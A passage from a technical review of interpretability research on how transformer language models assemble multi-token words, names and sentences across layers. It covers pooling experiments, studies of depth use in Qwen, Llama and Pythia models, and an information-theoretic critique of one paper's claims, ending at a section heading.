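Their control with random sequences also bears on which groups of tokens a model treats as units. When the original text was available, Phi-2 could copy nearly all the names from it but only 19% of random three-token sequences, even though it only had to find the last token and copy it along with the two before it. The model can apparently detect where a name begins, but nothing marks the start of a random sequence. This supports the constituent-aligned sense for names, though one trained input vector may be a poor way to convey "copy exactly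 three tokens".

#### Whether a name is ever complete

Morand and colleagues conclude that a name's representation forms gradually, with no clear location where it is "completed". To look for a layer that completes it, they compared the vector at the name's last token with the output of every attention and MLP block that contributed to it, and no block stood out. When they switched off one block at a time, only blocks in the first layer clearly changed the vector.

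This is evidence against the localised sense, but it is weaker than it looks. If several later blocks add the same information, removing any one of them will have little effect. The measure also covers the whole vector, in which a particular fact may take up very little space. If a vector is $(10, 1)$ and the second entry represents the country, deleting that entry leaves a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.995$$

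with the original. The vector would appear unchanged although the model had lost the country.

The exception for the first layer also fits the evidence for early assembly. A model that combines a name's tokens at the start and adds facts about the entity over the following layers would produce this pattern. The combining stage would then be fairly localised, even though the representation as a whole is not.

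The same method can show what a vector represents at different layers. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the vector at "Lights" led Phi-2 to write "City of Lights" from layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" from layer 11 and simply "Paris" from layer 26. It wrote "Eiffel Tower" from the vector at "landmark" in the last layer. The words in "City of Lights" do not themselves identify Paris, but the model could recover the reference from the vector at one position. Although this is a single, chosen example, it is informative because the model received only the vector and none of the surrounding text.

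A second example is less convincing because this time the model could also copy the answer from the sentence. In "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", the model produced "Mandelbrot" from the vector at "latter". But it gave the same answer from the bare embedding of "latter", which contains nothing about Mandelbrot, so the answer must have come from the sentence.

### Whole sentences at a full stop

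If a model can represent a name at its last token, it might represent a sentence at its full stop, the first position from which it can attend to all of the sentence's words. McCoy and colleagues tested this in seven open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B. They took the vector at the full stop from five depths in each model and trained a separate six-layer transformer to write out the preceding text from that vector alone, counting only word-for-word matches as correct.

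| Text before the full stop | Example | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| List of three to five nouns | lion, trouble, kindness | Typically above 85% |
| Simple sentence | The spy helped the poet | 100% |
| Complex sentence | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer | Typically above 50% |

The text can therefore be recovered, including the order of the words. But the simple sentences were fully recoverable at every depth, even after the first layer. One round of attention can bring the words of a short sentence to the full stop, but the model has probably not worked out the meaning by then. A powerful decoder can recover a sentence from a vector that has merely collected its words.

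#### The structure of the vector

To find out how the vector represents the text, McCoy and colleagues approximated it with tensor products, in which each word has a role. They trained the approximation to match the model's vectors and then gave it to the decoder instead. For simple sentences, the roles "subject", "verb" and "object" were enough for perfect reconstruction. For lists, the best roles combined a word's position from the start with its position from the end, so "kindness" in the example above is third from the start and first from the end. These approximations worked about as well as the real vectors.

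In complex sentences, where a word's position doesn't reliably indicate its grammatical role, position gave a much better fit than grammar. The representation at the full stop seems to preserve mainly word order, which is evidence against a unified representation in the constituent-aligned sense at that token.

The decoder sometimes did better on the approximations than on the original vectors. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it recovered 96% of complex sentences from the approximations and 71% from the originals. McCoy and colleagues think that the model follows the tensor-product structure imperfectly and that the approximation removes the noise. Some of that noise may be useful to the model, because the vector at a full stop also has to help predict the next sentence.

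They then tested whether they could replace one word in the vector. If $v$ is the vector, $r$ the role, and $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ the vectors for the two words, the edited version is

$$v' = v - W(f_{\text{old}} \otimes r) + W(f_{\text{new}} \otimes r),$$

where $W$ is the linear map that turns tensor products into vectors of the model's size. The decoder's output changed as predicted almost as often as it had been correct before the edit.

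The approximation also worked for combinations of word and role that McCoy and colleagues had left out of its training. When a text contained three unfamiliar combinations, identifying the words correctly but guessing their order would give the right answer one time in $3! = 6$. The approximations did substantially better, so the vectors appear to combine words and roles by a general rule.

These results show what a separate decoder can extract. As McCoy and colleagues point out, they do not show that the language model itself ever uses the vector at the full stop.

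#### What the model itself uses

McCoy and colleagues addressed this gap in GPT-OSS-20b with six tasks, including arithmetic and making sentences passive. They replaced the input's vectors at every layer with tensor-product approximations, then let the model generate its answer. With suitable roles, average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. The approximations worked best when each token's vector also represented the tokens before it, so the model's own vectors evidently contain usable information about earlier words.

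Edits to these vectors changed the model's answers as intended in 90% of cases on average, across 31 kinds of edit. For example, an edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" could move "polite" to the economists, so that the model responded as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tasks on passives and tenses, edits worked well when they followed the grammar of the sentence, but not when they followed only word order. The model thus uses grammar in these tasks, even if the vector at a full stop mainly reflects word order.

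The most relevant result for phrases comes from comparing full edits, which change every vector that should contain a trace of a word, with local edits, which change only the vector at the word itself. Local edits worked almost as well as full edits for replacing one word with another, but much less well for changing a word's place in the structure. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a word's identity is fairly local and that structure is more distributed across tokens.

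The vector at "polite" therefore does not by itself determine whom the word describes. The model could still have a unified representation of "polite tourists", most naturally at "tourists", the last token of the phrase. A local edit at "polite" would leave that representation unchanged, so the model would still treat the tourists as polite. Editing only the vectors at the two nouns would show whether those vectors represent the whole phrase or whether later layers also use the vector at "polite".

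## Whether information is more dispersed in larger models

McCoy and colleagues could recover whole sentences from single vectors in models as large as Gemma-3-27B. Aljaafari and colleagues report that larger models are more sensitive to pooling and infer that representations become more fragile with scale, though they tested no model above 8 billion parameters. If they are right, the evidence for early word assembly in Llama2-7B may not apply to much larger models.

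Part of their evidence comes from comparing different model families. They count Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B among the larger, more fragile models, but Gemma-2B is smaller than Qwen2.5-3B, which loses far less accuracy on definitions. They also suggest that deeper models combine tokens later and that wider MLPs make a model more vulnerable. But GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-3B are the deepest models they tested, with 36 layers each, and both lose much less accuracy on definitions than Gemma or Llama. Qwen2.5-3B also has wider MLPs than Llama3-3B.

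Model families differ in their tokenizers and training data, and a merged start-of-text token may explain much of the gap between them. Comparing models within a family removes most of these differences.

### Pooling losses within a family

The table gives the accuracy drops in percentage points for three of the tests, from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

| Test | GPT-2 (124M, 774M) | Llama 3 (3B, 8B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B) |
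|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, words, 25% depth, average of four pooling rules | 8.1 → 8.8 | 35.7 → 31.6 | 7.2 → 10.0 → 13.6 |
| Definitions, phrases, 25% depth, mean | 87.9 → 78.2 | Not reported | 76.8 → 84.7 → 89.9 |
| Synonyms, words, 75% depth, mean | 94.2 → 27.6 | 39.3 → 50.6 | 66.3 → 22.2 → 69.6 |

No family's losses rise steadily with size in all of its tests. Llama's losses fall with size on definitions but rise on synonyms. GPT-2's small increase in the first row could easily be chance, since the two models answered only about 850 and 1,350 definitions correctly before pooling. On synonyms, the middle Qwen model is far more robust than the smaller and larger ones, which size alone can't explain.

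These three tests could be unrepresentative, but the paper's appendix allows a broader comparison for mean pooling of words. It covers three model families, three tasks and four depths, which gives 36 comparisons between the smallest and largest model of a family. The larger model loses more accuracy in 11 of them and less in 25. It loses more in six of the twelve comparisons on definitions, three of twelve on synonyms and two of twelve on hypernyms. In 11 of the 36 comparisons, the two models' losses differ by less than one point. Without those, the larger model loses more in 8 and less in 17.

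Aljaafari and colleagues argue that larger models are more fragile, but they note in the same paragraph that Llama3-3B is more vulnerable than Llama3-8B on definitions.

Qwen's results on definitions are the strongest evidence for their claim that information is more dispersed in larger models. The average loss nearly doubles from the smallest model to the largest, too large an increase to be chance, and it still rises with model size after training on the task (5.2, 6.7 and 8.2 points). But the maximum rule accounts for just over half of the increase before training, and its results depend partly on which coordinates a model uses. With last-token pooling, the closest test of whether the last token is sufficient, the three models lose 14.9, 17.0 and 17.9 points. In GPT-2 and Llama 3, the corresponding losses are slightly smaller in the larger model.

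### What else changes with size

Models in one family usually share a tokenizer, so they receive the same word as the same tokens, but they differ in their number of layers. The three Qwen2.5 models tested have 24, 28 and 36 layers, so 25% depth means layer 6, 7 or 9. By that depth, the largest model has had three more layers than the smallest to combine each word's tokens, but it also has nine more layers left in which the pooled vectors can cause errors or the model can recover from them.

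This matters a lot for GPT-2, where layer 9 is at 75% depth in the small model and 25% in the large one. The table gives the losses on synonyms under mean pooling.

| Comparison | GPT-2, 124M | GPT-2, 774M |
|---|---|---|
| Same relative depth (75%) | 94.2 (layer 9) | 27.6 (layer 27) |
| Same layer number (9) | 94.2 | 97.6 |

The larger model looks far more robust than the smaller one at the same relative depth, but slightly less robust at the same layer number. Neither comparison is obviously the right one. Comparing by layer number makes more sense for word assembly, which takes a few layers and varies more with position encoding than with model size. Preparing the next-token prediction probably depends more on relative depth.

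The test examples also change with size. Because the accuracy drop counts only examples that a model answered correctly before pooling, a better model is tested on more examples, and the additional ones are probably harder. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered about 1,200 definitions correctly and Qwen2.5-3B about 2,000. Suppose pooling makes both models lose 5% of the 1,200 easier answers, and would make either lose 30% of the 800 harder ones. The small model then loses 5%, and the large one loses

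$$\frac{0.05 \times 1200 + 0.30 \times 800}{2000} = 15\%.$$

The large model would appear three times as fragile even though pooling affects both models in the same way on every kind of example. Aljaafari and colleagues could remove this confound by comparing the models only on examples that both get right.

### How larger models use their extra layers

Pooling tests do not separate dispersion across positions from dispersion across layers. Other researchers have studied layers more directly by asking what deeper models do with their extra layers. A deeper model could perform new steps that a shallower one has no room for, or it could spread the same steps over more layers. If it spreads the same steps out, a concept's representation would take more layers to form, though not necessarily a larger share of the network's layers.

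In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found evidence for the second possibility. They trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to each layer of Qwen2.5-14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's vectors. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of the 28-layer model corresponds roughly to the middle of the 48-layer one. They describe the larger model as a "stretched out" version of the smaller one, but caution that they tested only this pair.

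In a second experiment, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. If $h_l$ is the residual stream before layer $l$ in the normal run and $\bar h_l$ the stream in the run with a skipped layer, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}.$$

They also tried skipping the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on later tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. The same layers did matter for the prediction at the current token. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed the same pattern.

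This result matters for multi-token concepts because later tokens have to get their information about "northeastern" from its vectors. If the second half of the layers adds little that later tokens use, nearly everything they use about the word must be in its vectors by about the middle of the network. This appears to hold for models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. However, Csordás and colleagues used school mathematics problems and did not examine split words separately, so the result doesn't show whether later tokens rely on `astern` alone or on all four tokens.

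Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Its early layers seem to work largely independently, and the exchange of information between tokens that Csordás and colleagues measured starts only around layer 40, where one layer passes on most of what the previous ones have accumulated. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also combines the pieces of words this late, because it measures effects on tokens after a cut-off point, and most words lie entirely on one side of it. The model could assemble "northeastern" in its first few layers and still not pass the result on to later tokens until around layer 40.

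#### Measuring the turning point

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. They first measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. A negative cosine suggests that the layer is erasing something, and a positive one suggests that it is strengthening what is already there, so they took the change from negative to positive as the turning point. They also used the logit lens to find the layer where the difference from the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The table gives both turning points for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, along with each one as a share of the network's depth.

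| Model | Layers | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | Layer 20 (0.75) | Layer 22 (0.82) |
| 7B | 28 | Layer 20 (0.75) | Layer 25 (0.93) |
| 14B | 48 | Layer 32 (0.69) | Layer 41 (0.88) |
| 32B | 64 | Layer 46 (0.73) | Layer 58 (0.92) |

By the first measure, the turning point stays at roughly the same relative depth as models get larger. The 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers, and their turning points are at the same layer despite the difference in parameters. By the second measure, the turning point seems to shift slightly towards later layers in larger models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, the second measure puts the turning point at layer 1 on school mathematics and at layer 24 on competition problems.

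#### Smaller steps

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns a token's vector. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turn it by almost 90 degrees, while most middle layers turn it by much smaller angles that are similar to one another. This holds for 99.6% of tokens, and the exceptions are mostly the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the first and last layers still turn the vector by large angles, but the middle layers each turn it less, by an average angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

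They also fitted a formula to about 200 published training results and found that the part of a model's error due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers $\ell$. They argue that many layers make similar, imperfect contributions whose errors partly cancel. If each of $\ell$ layers supplies an estimate with an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the estimates has an error variance of

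$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\ell},$$

so doubling the number of layers halves it.

On this account, a concept's representation in a large model could involve many layers without any of them holding a distinct part of it. No single layer would complete the representation, and removing one would do little harm. The representation would not be unified in the localised sense, but the last token's vector could still be readable and sufficient. The large first step in models of every depth would also fit the evidence that word assembly starts in the earliest layers and doesn't take proportionally more layers in deeper models. However, Liu and colleagues did not look at words split into several tokens.

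The even spread over the middle layers may also depend on how the layers are connected. *DepthBench* (2026) compares the usual residual stream with newer designs, including one with four parallel streams, and reports that changes between layers are larger and less even in the newer designs.

#### Easy and hard inputs

Neither Csordás and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues found any sign that models use more of their layers on harder problems. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree. They gave models short stories about family relations. For example, given "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", a model had to name Elizabeth's relation to Michael. Problems count as harder when the model has to combine more relations, and every answer is a single token.

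In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, plausible answers to easier stories appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier than answers to harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also answered poorly at every level of difficulty, so they may not have had a correct computation that could finish earlier on easier stories.

Curth and colleagues also measured when information moves between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", then copied a vector at one position and layer from the model's run on the original story into its run on the changed one. The score, as in Busigin and Pinter's experiments, is the share of the gap between the two runs that the copy closes. Here the gap is the difference in how strongly the model prefers the old answer over the new one.

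If copying the vector at the changed word restores the answer, later positions do not yet hold all the information from that word that the answer depends on. With longer chains of relations, models generally started moving this information at an earlier layer and used more layers to move it. How long information stays dispersed across positions therefore depends partly on the problem, and a larger model could look more or less dispersed at 25% depth only because it was tested on a different kind of example. These experiments usually used 30 examples for each combination of model and chain length, and covered only some of the models.

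### Features that span several layers

Interpretability researchers also describe some learned features as distributed across layers, but this does not necessarily mean the features are fragmented. If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, a feature that remains in the residual stream for twenty layers may appear as twenty separate features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders to deal with this in a preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) describes the original purpose of crosscoders as tracking features distributed across layers.

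A crosscoder takes the vectors at one position from several layers and represents them with a single list of feature activities $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l E_l h_l + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_l = D_l f + c_l .$$

The matrices $E_l$ take input from each layer, and the matrices $D_l$ reconstruct each layer's vector from the same activities. Training keeps most activities at zero, so each vector involves only a few features.

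Suppose layer 5 adds 2 units of "northeastern" to the vector at `astern`, and later layers don't change that amount. In a second model, layers 5 to 8 each add half a unit, so the vector contains 0.5, 1, 1.5 and then 2 units. A crosscoder could represent the word as one feature spanning these four layers in both models. But if later components need at least 1.5 units, the representation is complete after layer 5 in the first model and only after layer 7 in the second.

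The second model builds the word gradually, but in the first, the feature spans several layers only because the residual stream keeps what a layer writes. A feature written in a single step would therefore span more layers in a deeper model, so the number of layers per feature is a poor measure of fragmentation. This kind of crosscoder also reads one position at a time, so it can't show whether the information is spread over `he` and `astern`.

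Even the number of layers a crosscoder feature appears to span may be misleading. According to *fmxcoders*, a 2026 conference paper, standard crosscoder features seem to be spread evenly over the layers they reconstruct, but on average one or two layers determine whether a feature is active. *fmxcoders* treats this as a failure to find features that really involve several layers. However, the same result would be expected for a feature that persists across layers, because detecting it in one layer is enough to know it is present in the others.

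A cross-layer transcoder models what the MLPs do instead of what the stream contains. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If MLPs in five successive layers strengthen the same fact at "Needle", one feature can describe their combined effect. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with such a transcoder, and a companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, as Simon Willison reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

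The transcoder can also make a computation look simpler than it is. Suppose one layer identifies the Space Needle and the next uses that result to add "Seattle". A transcoder feature that recognises the landmark could write "Seattle" directly into the second layer's output, and the explanation would then omit the intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a short project posted on LessWrong, found this kind of shortcut in a small logical model whose true computation was known, and preliminary signs of it in real language models. A transcoder feature that writes to many layers therefore doesn't prove that the model itself represents the concept that way.

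### The largest models tested

The tests most directly relevant to multi-token concepts used fairly small models. The table lists the largest model in the results described so far.

| Test | Study | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling phrases | Aljaafari and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B (largest with published figures) |
| Copying vectors between split words | Busigin and Pinter | BLOOM-7B1 |
| Pooling words | Aljaafari and colleagues | Llama3-8B |
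| Blocking attention within words | Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B |
| Mapping a small model's layers to a large one's | Csordás and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Repeating a word from its last token's vector | Mehta and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Skipping layers | Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B |

Claude 3.5 Haiku is missing from the table because Anthropic has not disclosed its size.

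None of these studies tested a frontier model released in 2026. Most of the methods require a model's internal vectors, which outsiders can't access for closed models, and developers may have run similar tests without publishing them. The evidence on very large models concerns how they use their layers, while the evidence on whether a word's last token is enough to represent the whole word comes from models with at most about 30 billion parameters.

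## Whether the training objective or the architecture causes dispersion

Aljaafari and colleagues offer two explanations for the dispersion they infer from their pooling results. Training to predict the next token may encourage models to combine tokens late, or transformers may have an architectural limit that ordinary training can't overcome. A different training method could remove the first cause, but overcoming the second would require a different kind of model.

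### The argument from information theory

The first explanation relies on three ideas from information theory. The entropy of an unknown quantity $Y$ measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only about 0.47. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one quantity, $Z$, reduces the uncertainty about another:

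$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z),$$

where $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the entropy of $Y$ that remains, on average, after learning $Z$. If $Y$ and $Z$ are independent, their mutual information is zero. The data processing inequality says that computation can't create information. If $W$ depends only on $Z$ (and perhaps on chance), then

$$I(Y;W) \le I(Y;Z).$$

Let $X$ be the input, $R_l(X)$ its vectors at layer $l$, and $Y$ the next token. Aljaafari and colleagues' argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

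1. Training maximises $I(Y;R_L(X))$, the information about the next token at the final layer $L$. It does not directly optimise the earlier layers.
2. Tokenizers minimise the redundancy between neighbouring tokens, so these tokens have little mutual information.
3. Pooling two vectors does little harm if they have high mutual information, and more harm if they don't.
4. Models therefore have an incentive to pass on the features of separate tokens in the early layers and combine them later.

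On this account, pooling does most damage in the early layers because it combines the tokens before the model would have done so itself.

### Information about the next token cannot grow with depth

Each layer computes its vectors from those of the previous layer and nothing else. By the data processing inequality,

$$I(Y;R_L(X)) \le \dots \le I(Y;R_1(X)) \le I(Y;X).$$

So the final layer can't contain more information about the next token than the first layer does, however long the training lasts. (This applies to all positions together. A single position can gain information, because attention copies it there from other positions.)

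The layers may not lose any information either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that transformer language models give different input texts different sequences of vectors, and that training preserves this property. They also ran billions of tests on six models and found no two inputs that produced the same representation. The proof requires certain conditions, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets all of them.

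If the final vectors determine the input, the vectors at every earlier layer must determine it too, because the final vectors are computed only from them. All the quantities in the chain above are then equal, so the amount of information is the wrong measure of what the layers accomplish. The result also doesn't show that any word has a unified representation, because it concerns the whole sequence of vectors and would hold even for a model that kept every token entirely separate.

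Information can become easier for later components to use as depth increases. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains as much information as the original text, but a reader who can't break the code learns practically nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes the existing information usable.

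To measure this, Xu and colleagues specify a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the reader may use. They define

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z)$ is the average error, in bits, of the best method in $\mathcal{V}$ that has access to $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the error of the best method without it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

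Two fair, independent bits, $A$ and $B$, illustrate the difference. Suppose the next token depends on their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The pair $(A, B)$ contains 1 bit of information about the answer. But a reader that can only take a weighted sum of the entries and turn it into a probability does no better than guessing, so the usable information is 0. If a layer adds the product $AB$ as a third entry, the reader can calculate

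$$A + B - 2AB,$$

which is exactly the exclusive-or. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1.

A language model's last step resembles this simple reader, since it also turns weighted sums of a vector's entries into probabilities. The first premise is therefore sound if it means that training makes information about the next token usable for that step. But read this way, the premise doesn't favour late integration, because a model could compute the exclusive-or in its second layer and keep the result in the residual stream until the end.

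### What pooling loses depends on the target

The third premise fails in the same example. The two bits are independent, so their mutual information is 0, and the premise implies that pooling them should lose useful information. But if the target is their exclusive-or, the sum $S = A + B$ keeps the full bit of information about the target, because $S$ is 0 or 2 when the bits are the same and 1 when they differ.

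If the target is $A$ instead, the sum reveals it only when $S$ is 0 or 2, which happens half the time. When $S$ is 1, either bit could be the one that is set, and the uncertainty about $A$ is still 1 bit. The sum therefore keeps

$$I(A;S) = 1 - \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5 \text{ bits}.$$

Both cases use the same tokens and pooling rule, so the loss can't depend only on the mutual information between the tokens.

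High mutual information doesn't guarantee that pooling is safe, either. Suppose $B$ is always the opposite of $A$. Each bit then determines the other, so they are fully redundant. But their sum is always 1, so it contains no information about $A$.

| Relation between the bits | Mutual information | Target | Kept by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 bits | Exclusive-or | 1 bit |
| Independent | 0 bits | $A$ | 0.5 bits |
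| Identical | 1 bit | $A$ | 1 bit |
| Opposite | 1 bit | $A$ | 0 bits |

Real token vectors have thousands of entries, which makes complete cancellation unlikely. If the first token represents its bit as $(A, 0)$ and the second as $(0, B)$, their sum is $(A, B)$, which preserves both bits even though they are independent. In a high-dimensional space, most sums of two vectors probably still determine both vectors. Pooling would then destroy little information, and any loss of accuracy would come from later layers that can't use the pooled vector.

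### Whether tokenizers remove redundancy

The second premise is partly true, because the merges in byte-pair encoding remove many predictable sequences from the text, but the procedure doesn't calculate mutual information. Each merge shortens the text and adds an entry to the vocabulary, whereas Aljaafari and colleagues say that tokenizers minimise redundancy to reduce the size of the vocabulary.

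The pieces of a split word often remain highly predictable from one another, because the tokenizer left them separate for being rare, not for being independent. Suppose `astern` makes up one in a million tokens overall, but half of the tokens that follow `_n`, `ort` and `he`. The first three pieces of "northeastern" then make the fourth 500,000 times more likely, a gain of

$$\log_2 500{,}000 \approx 19 \text{ bits}.$$

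These figures are invented, but the general pattern is hard to avoid. Mutual information is an average over all pairs of neighbouring tokens, and rare words contribute little to it, so it could be low even if the pieces of almost every split word depended strongly on one another.

The premise also conflicts with the pooling test's assumption that a word's tokens share much of their information. If tokenizers have removed most of that shared information, a loss of accuracy is weak evidence about whether the model has formed a stable representation.

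The mutual information between two tokens can also differ from that between their vectors. Once attention has copied $A$ to the second position, the first position holds $A$ and the second holds $(A, B)$, so they share 1 bit even though the original tokens shared none. Detokenization should therefore make a word's vectors more redundant within the first few layers, regardless of the tokenizer.

### Whether training rewards delay

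Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow from them. The published argument for delay rests on the data processing inequality. For three successive layers $p < q < r$, Aljaafari and colleagues write

$$I(R_p(X);R_r(X)) \le I(R_p(X);R_q(X)),$$

so a later layer can't share more information with layer $p$ than an intermediate one does. The inequality is correct, but it describes every deterministic network, including one that combines all its tokens in the first layer. If the layers lose nothing, as Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies, both sides are equal.

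In their 2025 preprint, Aljaafari and colleagues wrote that later layers have more information about the input than earlier ones, which contradicts the data processing inequality. They concluded that models have an incentive to delay. The published paper corrects the direction of the inequality but keeps the conclusion, so the inequality probably did little to support it.

The preprint also describes training as maximising the sum, over all layers, of the information about the next token. Training doesn't do this, since the loss depends only on the final output. If it did, and the sum measured usable information, training would reward early integration, because a feature that became usable in layer 3 would count in that layer and every later one, while a feature that became usable in layer 30 would count only a few times.

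Combining tokens early is also useful because other computations depend on the result. For example, a model must identify the country a text mentions before it can name the capital. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by splitting single-token country names into two tokens and prompting Llama2-7B for the capital. They then deleted the MLP outputs that most resembled the country's name, in about 5% of layers.

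| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Name left whole | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs deleted | 74% |
| Split, outputs carrying the name deleted | 41% |

The model evidently uses the reassembled name to find the capital, and it can do more with a name when more layers remain after the name is complete.

The observed timing fits this explanation better than it fits a theory of delay. Llama2-7B assembles most words within the first fifth of its layers. Kaplan and colleagues also measured attention in 5,571 two-token words and found that the second token attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, after which the attention falls by up to 90%. In later layers, the second token of a split word attends to the preceding token less than a single-token word does. This suggests that the model takes in the first token's information early and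 needs little more from that token at the second token's position.

A narrower version of the theory could still be true. Models may combine phrases later than words, and GPT-2 takes longer to assemble words than Llama2-7B. But models with different position encodings have the same training objective, so the objective alone can't explain why some take several times as many layers as others to assemble words.

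Early pooling lowers accuracy the most, but that isn't good evidence for delay either, because early pooling would also interrupt a model that assembles words as fast as it can. A more specific test would compare split words whose pieces predict one another well with split words whose pieces don't. If Aljaafari and colleagues are right, the first group should lose less accuracy when pooled at the same layer.

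### What fine-tuning changed

After three passes of fine-tuning on the tasks, the models were generally more robust to pooling but still lost accuracy when pooled. Aljaafari and colleagues interpret the remaining losses as a sign of "an architectural rather than training limitation". The table gives some of the losses on definitions under word-level pooling, in percentage points.

| Model | Pooling rule and depth | Before training | After training |
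|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Maximum, 1% | 97.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemma-2B | Last token, 25% | 88.5 | 50.5 |
| Llama3-8B | Last token, 25% | 94.6 | 91.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Last token, 75% | 60.4 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Maximum, 25% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-2, 774M | Maximum, 1% | 8.1 | 10.6 |

Several of these losses fall by roughly 40 to 50%, although the architecture stayed the same and the training wasn't aimed at pooling. This suggests that much of the original sensitivity came from what the models had learned. Llama3-8B's early losses under last-token pooling barely change, but a deleted start-of-text token might explain those losses. Training on ordinary prompts would give the model no practice at working without that token.

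The remaining losses could come from training rather than the architecture, because Aljaafari and colleagues describe no training in which the models had to work with pooled vectors. A model that can always attend to every token of a word during training isn't pushed to learn to work without them. To test whether the architecture is the limit, researchers would have to pool words during training and see whether the model still failed. The simplest test would repeat the same three passes with pooling switched on at 25% depth for a random half of the prompts.

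### Models that pool during training

Other researchers have trained models with pooling from the start, mainly to save computation. Nawrot, Chorowski and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Transformers with Dynamic Token Pooling*, built small transformers that read text one character at a time. The first two layers process every character. The model then divides the text into segments, averages the vectors in each segment, and passes the averages through eight middle layers. It copies the results back to the individual characters, and two more layers predict the next character.

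The copying step must not give earlier characters information about later ones. A segment's average contains information about its last character, so only that character receives the segment's result. The segment's other characters receive the result for the previous segment.

Nawrot and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the segments, including ending a segment after every space and imitating a separately trained tokenizer. They measured how well the model predicted text in average bits per character, where lower is better.

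| Segments | English (text8) | Finnish | Hebrew | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 1.143 | 0.945 | 1.274 | 1.065 |
| Four characters each | 1.166 | 0.961 | 1.304 | 1.087 |
| Split at spaces | 1.133 | 0.955 | 1.284 | 1.057 |
| Learned from a tokenizer | 1.134 | 0.937 | 1.270 | 1.058 |

In English, pooling whole words made predictions slightly better than no pooling, even though the middle layers processed a sequence 5.7 times shorter. Pooling arbitrary groups of four characters made predictions worse in every language, so the choice of units matters. Splitting at spaces worked less well in Hebrew and in Finnish, where the average segment was almost eight characters long.

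Nawrot and colleagues also tried keeping only the last vector of each segment. In English with segments split at spaces, this gave 1.144 bits, compared with 1.133 for averaging and 1.143 for no pooling. Averaging therefore worked better for these models, but keeping only the last vector worked almost as well as no pooling.

These results show that most of a transformer's layers can work with one vector per word when trained to do so. That vector may not have been sufficient for everything, because a skip connection also carried the separate character vectors from the first two layers directly to the last two, which kept each word's spelling available near the output. The models were small, with 28 to 69 million parameters.

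#### Learning where to divide the text

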